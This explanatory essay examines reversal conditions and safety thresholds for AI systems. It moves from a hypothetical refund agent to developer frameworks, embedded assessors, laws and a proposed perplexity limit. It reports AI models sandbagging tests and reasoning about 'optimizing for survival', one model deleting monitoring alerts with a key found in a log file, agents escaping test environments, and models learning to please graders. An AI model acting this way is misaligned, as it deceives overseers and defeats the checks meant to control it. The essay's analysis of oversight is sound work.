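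### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government bases policy on them. The term Goodhart's law now covers the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to improve it.

The refund agent's decision record is open to this problem because it doesn't count underpayments as errors. Suppose the supplier knows that 11 errors will stop the agent and adjusts it to be careful with doubtful claims, so the agent starts to round them down. In the next sample, the number of refunds counted as wrong falls from nine to two, but 40 customers get $30 less than they should.

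Every number the retailer watches has improved: the error rate is lower, the daily payout is lower, and the savings look larger. Some of the 40 customers will complain, and others will shop elsewhere. The supplier may not know what happened if it just trained the agent until the error count fell. The retailer needs a second measure that gets worse when someone games the first, such as the number of customers underpaid.

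The same thing can happen by chance, without any change in behaviour. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of the agent that all get 2% of refunds wrong, tests each on 400 cases and sends the retailer the one with the fewest errors. That version will more likely than not have made three errors or fewer, a measured error rate below 1%. Once in use, it will still get 2% of refunds wrong. A new test on cases that weren't used in the selection would reveal this.

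### When the model distorts the evidence

All of these problems can occur with ordinary software. AI models add another, because they can respond to the test itself.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and reported that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use.

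Apollo found low rates of covert behaviour overall. But the pressure Karnofsky described also applies to the model. If a high score leads to restrictions, both the developer and the model may have a reason to prefer a low one.

Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of cases wrong when it recognises a test and 4% wrong otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test cases, its measured error rate is

> 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

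The agent would pass the restart test more than half the time, since the test allows up to five errors in 400. An agent that got 4% wrong in the test as well would almost never pass.

Højmark and colleagues found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please whoever scores it. Such a model might score well just because it has learned what the grader likes. For example, a refund agent might learn that checkers rarely question decisions that quote the returns policy, and start quoting it whether or not it applies. This is a good reason for staff to decide each sampled case without seeing the agent's answer.

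A model can also tamper with the alerts that a trigger relies on. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex had to attack a simulated network that would lock it out if it set off too many alerts. It found a key in a log file, used it to access the alert system, deleted the alerts, and finished the task. OpenAI had told it to attack the network, so it wasn't disobeying. But a reversal condition based on the number of alerts would have missed the attack.

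METR has also found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered, and a trigger can't fire on data that nobody collects.

### Repairs and what they cost

Each of these failures has a repair, but none of the repairs is free:

| Failure | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A clause has two readings | The stricter one applies until someone amends it | A far-fetched reading can stop a good agent |
| The threshold moves | Report results under the old and new definitions | Extra work, some of it on a measure that may be flawed |
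| Declaring a crossing is expensive | Begin with milder actions | A slower response if the danger is real |
| Someone chooses the best test or relabels errors | A separate team draws the sample and counts the errors | Pay, access to records, and less knowledge of the system |
| Someone splits a payment or a release | Count everything since the last full test | More full tests |
| The number improves but the service doesn't | Add measures that get worse when someone games the first | More false alarms |
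| The supplier or model prepares for the test | Use hidden cases taken from real work | The supplier can't learn from its failures, and the cases wear out |
| The model pleases the grader | Judge the outcome without seeing the model's explanation | Checks take longer |

Adding measures, like checking every week, raises the chance of a false alarm. If a sound agent has a 4% chance of failing each of four unrelated measures, it has a 15% chance of failing at least one. Bringing the total back to about 4% requires cutting the false alarm rate of each measure to 1%. For wrong refunds, this means raising the limit from 10 errors to 12 in a sample of 400. The chance of missing an agent with a 3.5% error rate then rises from about 17% to about 35%, so two well-chosen measures are probably better than four.

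Keeping test cases secret helps most against a supplier that trains its agent on the test. The retailer could keep 200 past refunds secret, replace 50 of them each quarter and give the old ones to the supplier, so that the supplier can still learn from the agent's mistakes. This works less well against a model that recognises tests, because it may detect that a customer is invented. Testing the model on live work avoids that problem, but its errors then affect real customers, and nobody can test a model's ability to make weapons this way.

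Developers can assume the worst about doubtful answers. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and refuses 8%, its score is 68%. This makes a cautious model look more dangerous than it is. The method also misses a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. To address this, OpenAI's framework suggests tests that overcome the deception, or a deliberately high estimate of what the model could do.

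A separate measurer has less to lose from a bad result. The retailer can use its finance team, or another company if finance also wants the savings. A developer would need outsiders with enough access to run their own tests, and it is difficult to decide what powers those outsiders should have.

Milder actions mostly help with the reluctance to declare. At present, the refund agent's record has nothing between normal operation and full staff approval, which costs $10,000. The retailer could add an earlier step:

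> If staff find 8 to 10 wrong refunds among the latest 400 checked, the agent's limit falls to $100 the same day, and finance checks 200 refunds a week instead of 100 until the number is below 8.

A sound agent with a 1.5% error rate would set off this trigger in about one sample in five. The extra checks cost only about $500 a week, and staff have to approve more of the larger refunds, so people have little reason to dispute the ninth error. An agent with a 3.5% error rate would set off either this trigger or the stricter one 97% of the time.

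A ladder like this can also become an excuse to add another round of checks after each bad result and never reach the top step. The retailer should limit how long the milder step can last, perhaps to four weeks, after which staff approve every refund unless the count has fallen. It shouldn't use a ladder at all when a single event does serious harm. If the agent shows one customer another customer's address, lowering the refund limit won't prevent another leak.

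## Who can hold a decision-maker to a condition?

A separate finance team can count the refund agent's errors honestly, but someone still has to stop the agent when the team finds the eleventh. Whether anyone does depends on who knows about the result, what they can force the retailer to do, and who pays them. The same is true of a developer whose model reaches a threshold.

| Who | What they can see | What they can compel | Who pays them |
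|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The reports that reach them | An immediate stop, if they control the agent's access | The organisation |
| The board | Mostly what executives show it | New terms, or a new chief executive | The organisation |
| Staff | Daily work, including results that nobody reported | Nothing directly | The organisation |
| A customer with a contract | Whatever the contract entitles it to see | Payment or an exit, after a breach | Itself |
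| An outside assessor | Whatever the developer agrees to show it | Usually nothing | Donors, clients or the developer |
| A government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fines, and sometimes withdrawal | The public |

### Inside the organisation

The decision record names the finance director as the person who restricts the agent. That works only if the director can personally cut off the agent's payment access. If the director has to ask an IT manager who reports to the head of customer service, somebody else has the power to stop the agent.

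The director's pay matters too. At an error rate of 3.5%, the agent saves $1,600 a week in staff time but pays out $2,800 in wrong refunds. If the director's bonus counts only the saved staff time, the director has a financial reason to keep an agent that loses the retailer $1,200 a week.

A board can supervise the owner, but it meets too rarely to handle emergencies, so it is better suited to approving amendments. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits only to presenting material changes to two boards "for oversight" and publishing them, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. One of the two is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

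Critics doubt that the Foundation's board is independent enough. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, which has investors to satisfy. One of the other two, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, that committee can require safeguards or halt a release, so it could enforce a condition, but it depends on someone telling it that a trigger has been met.

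Staff are often the first to know when results are misreported. A refund clerk might see a supervisor relabel errors as goodwill gestures, and an engineer might know that a team ran a test three times and reported only the best score. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects some of these employees. A large developer may not retaliate against them, and it must give them an anonymous way to report a danger, send them monthly updates, and brief its officers and directors on reports every quarter. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team may not qualify.

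Such a channel can't stop a model, but it makes it harder to hide that a trigger has been met. If ten employees know, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. With that chance of a report, the developer facing a $500 million pause in the earlier example would declare a crossing once it was about 77% sure. Employees who all fear the same manager don't decide independently, so the real chance of a report could be much lower.

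### Contracts with suppliers

The retailer can't see inside its supplier, so it has to negotiate for the information its condition needs. A useful clause would be:

> The supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing the model behind the agent, and must keep the old version available for 90 days after the change. If it changes the model without notice, it must pay for the agent's wrong refunds until staff have checked 400 drafts from the new version.

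A small retailer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, which often limit the supplier's liability. If the retailer pays $1,000 a month and the limit is a year's fees, it can recover at most $12,000. An agent with a 10% error rate would lose more than that in two weeks. Suing also takes far longer than the emergency lasts. The contract is therefore most useful for getting notice and records, which let the retailer apply its own condition in time.

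### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessors normally test a finished model from a distance. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on November 16:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
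| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, from early December |

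These assessors can see much more than the public. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to several models, including at least one for internal use only, and to the models' raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

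NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a hidden test result. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

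The dispute is partly about which promise OpenAI was keeping. In September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), finds it plausible that the November programme satisfies the accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge. The term "employee-like" would have been easier to enforce if Altman had listed the systems and conversations it covered.

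None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee also receives Transluce's full findings. This is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee can halt a release and the findings give it information that executives didn't write.

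The public gets less information than the committee. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model applies before release. If Transluce found evidence that an internal model had reached the Critical level, it could tell the committee but not the public.

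Apollo has negotiated some protection against selective editing, through what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers of Apollo's report should at least be able to tell where evidence is missing.

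Some of these terms improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Transluce now has editorial control, apart from the restrictions above. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, because the model may already be on sale by the time the public hears about it.

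Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access to their models. Unpaid assessors can criticise a developer without losing a fee, but they can still lose access. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

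OpenAI could give the assessors some power without letting them run the company:

> If two assessors tell the Safety and Security Committee in writing that a model has reached Critical, OpenAI must pause training of that model within 24 hours. Training may resume once the committee has published its reasons for disagreeing, or once the safeguards for a Critical model are in place.

The assessors would sometimes be wrong, and a pause on a large run is expensive. But the committee could end a mistaken pause in a day by explaining why it disagreed.

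### What three laws require

A law can require a developer to publish its safety framework, to follow what it published, or to meet a standard that someone else set. Publication lets outsiders check whether the developer does what it said it would. A duty to follow the framework lets a government punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but a developer can satisfy that duty by committing to very little. Of the three requirements, only a standard set by someone else limits how weak the commitments can be.

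| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its general-purpose AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025, and fines since August 2, 2026 |
| Publish a framework? | Yes, and explain material changes within 30 days | Yes | The regulator gets the framework. The public may get only a summary. |
| Follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
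| Meet a set standard? | No | No | In part. Developers must assess and reduce severe risks, but they define their own risk levels. |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This resembles a set standard, but each company judges for itself whether the risks of its model are acceptable.

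For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If obeying a condition would cost that company $500 million, the threat of the maximum fine is enough to make it obey when the chance of being fined exceeds one in three. California's $1 million fine would barely affect that calculation, so its law relies more on the embarrassment of a public case. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex but couldn't sue.

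Which document the law makes binding also matters. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets these legal requirements. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under California's law. It kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework has a top tier for cyberattacks that closely matches Critical, and in it OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the promise to halt development appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

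So California's duty to follow a published framework may not cover OpenAI's strictest promise. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor might use that rule if OpenAI ignored its promise to halt. That would be harder to prove than a breach of OpenAI's designated framework.

The EU code comes closer to requiring a reversal condition. When a signatory decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it must record the foreseeable circumstances in which its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI commits to this in its governance framework. It also commits to updating its report on a model if, for example, further training changes what the model can do or a serious incident occurs. These commitments cover the belief behind the decision and at least the beginnings of a trigger for reconsidering it. But OpenAI doesn't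 have to decide in advance what it would do if those circumstances arose, and outsiders may never see the full record.

OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids some unnecessary reporting, but users may stay on the old model long after the new one comes out.

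European enforcement may begin soon. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law's scope. If they are right, the largest fines would not apply to the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

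### Two models withdrawn in June

The US government has acted much faster than this. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet Anthropic had to withdraw its models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

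The public record seems to give the dates of both decisions but no threshold for either. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell what would get their own models withdrawn, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's came back because the company had fixed a problem or because the government had changed its mind.

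There can be good reasons for some secrecy. If the government published the exact attack a model had helped with, it might help attackers. But it could publish a condition without those details:

> The department will order a model's withdrawal if government testers can use the public version to complete any attack from a classified list. Within ten working days of receiving a corrected version, the testers will try every attack on the list again. If none works, the department will lift the order the same day.

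The retailer also has to plan for its supplier losing a model. If the loss lasted 19 days, staff would have to decide nearly 1,100 refunds by hand. Monitoring error rates would give no warning of the loss, so the retailer needs the same trained people and manual process that a rollback requires.

### A shared limit for rival developers

A government order can also leave rivals free to continue, whereas the shared limits OpenAI has called for would apply to every leading developer.

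On November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist proposed a measure for them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

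> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. These conversions assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

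Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common perplexity limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Unlike the thresholds in most safety frameworks, such a limit could apply before anyone had discovered a particular dangerous ability.

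Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Eight days later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes their principle that the limits should evolve and considers their essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

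That is too harsh on a proposal meant to start a discussion, and several OpenAI employees said it wasn't a specific rule. But it is still a long way from a usable condition:

| Part of a condition | What the proposal offers | What developers would still have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Better prediction brings surprising new abilities | What result would show this to be wrong |
| Measurement | Perplexity "and other measurements" | The text, the adjustment between companies, and the other measurements |
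| Threshold | No value | A number |
| Time | No start date | When the limit begins, and how often to measure |
| Action | Developers don't cross the limit | Whether to stop training, internal use or both |
| Restart | A concrete milestone in monitoring | A test that a new monitor must pass |

The most serious omission is a numerical limit. Without one, every developer could endorse the principle today and later argue for a limit just above its next model.

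### Can developers compare their scores?

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the log probabilities each assigns to its tokens sum to −1,040. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,600 scores 0.65 and seems to have crossed a limit of 0.68.

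Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this. If the passage has 6,000 characters, both models score 0.173. OpenAI's employees replied that such an adjustment isn't hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. Developers would still need to use the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admitted it had little such text for its own measurements.

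Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, and complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative. Such tests relate more directly to the harm, but each one covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their perplexity scores anyway. Even if the scores aren't comparable between companies, they would show how fast each company's models are improving.

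### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in an early stage of training. Developers then train the model further, for example to reason through problems, and this can make it much more capable without improving the score. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

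Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this effect from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on an index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading developers, a level of ability that would otherwise arrive in 12 months would take about 23. The extra 11 months or so could be enough to finish a safeguard, but progress would continue. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to those developers, who would also put more effort into later training if a limit blocked the earlier stage.

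Developers could also game the measure by making a model worse at predicting text in ways that hardly affect its usefulness. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on computing power and doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A milestone that nobody can reach would turn the limit into a permanent ban, which developers would be under great pressure to abandon.

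A more complete version, with invented numbers, might read:

> From March 1, 2027, a developer must stop training a model if it scores below 0.15 per character on a secret text, or above 170 on an agreed capability index. An outside assessor measures both every week, and training must also stop if a measurement is more than two days late. Training may resume once assessors have planted 100 hidden faults in the model and the developer's monitors have found at least 95.

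The capability index covers later training, and the secret text makes the first score harder to game. Developers would dispute all of these numbers and whether planted faults resemble real ones. The assessor would also need access to models in training, which some of OpenAI's embedded assessors don't have now.

Every leading developer would also have to sign, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that this will be difficult. If one company's refusal released all the others, the least careful developer would decide when the limit ended; otherwise, the careful developers could fall behind. A government can bind a company that won't sign. The EU, for example, can restrict a model's access to its market, but this would do little to stop a developer that used its most capable model only internally.
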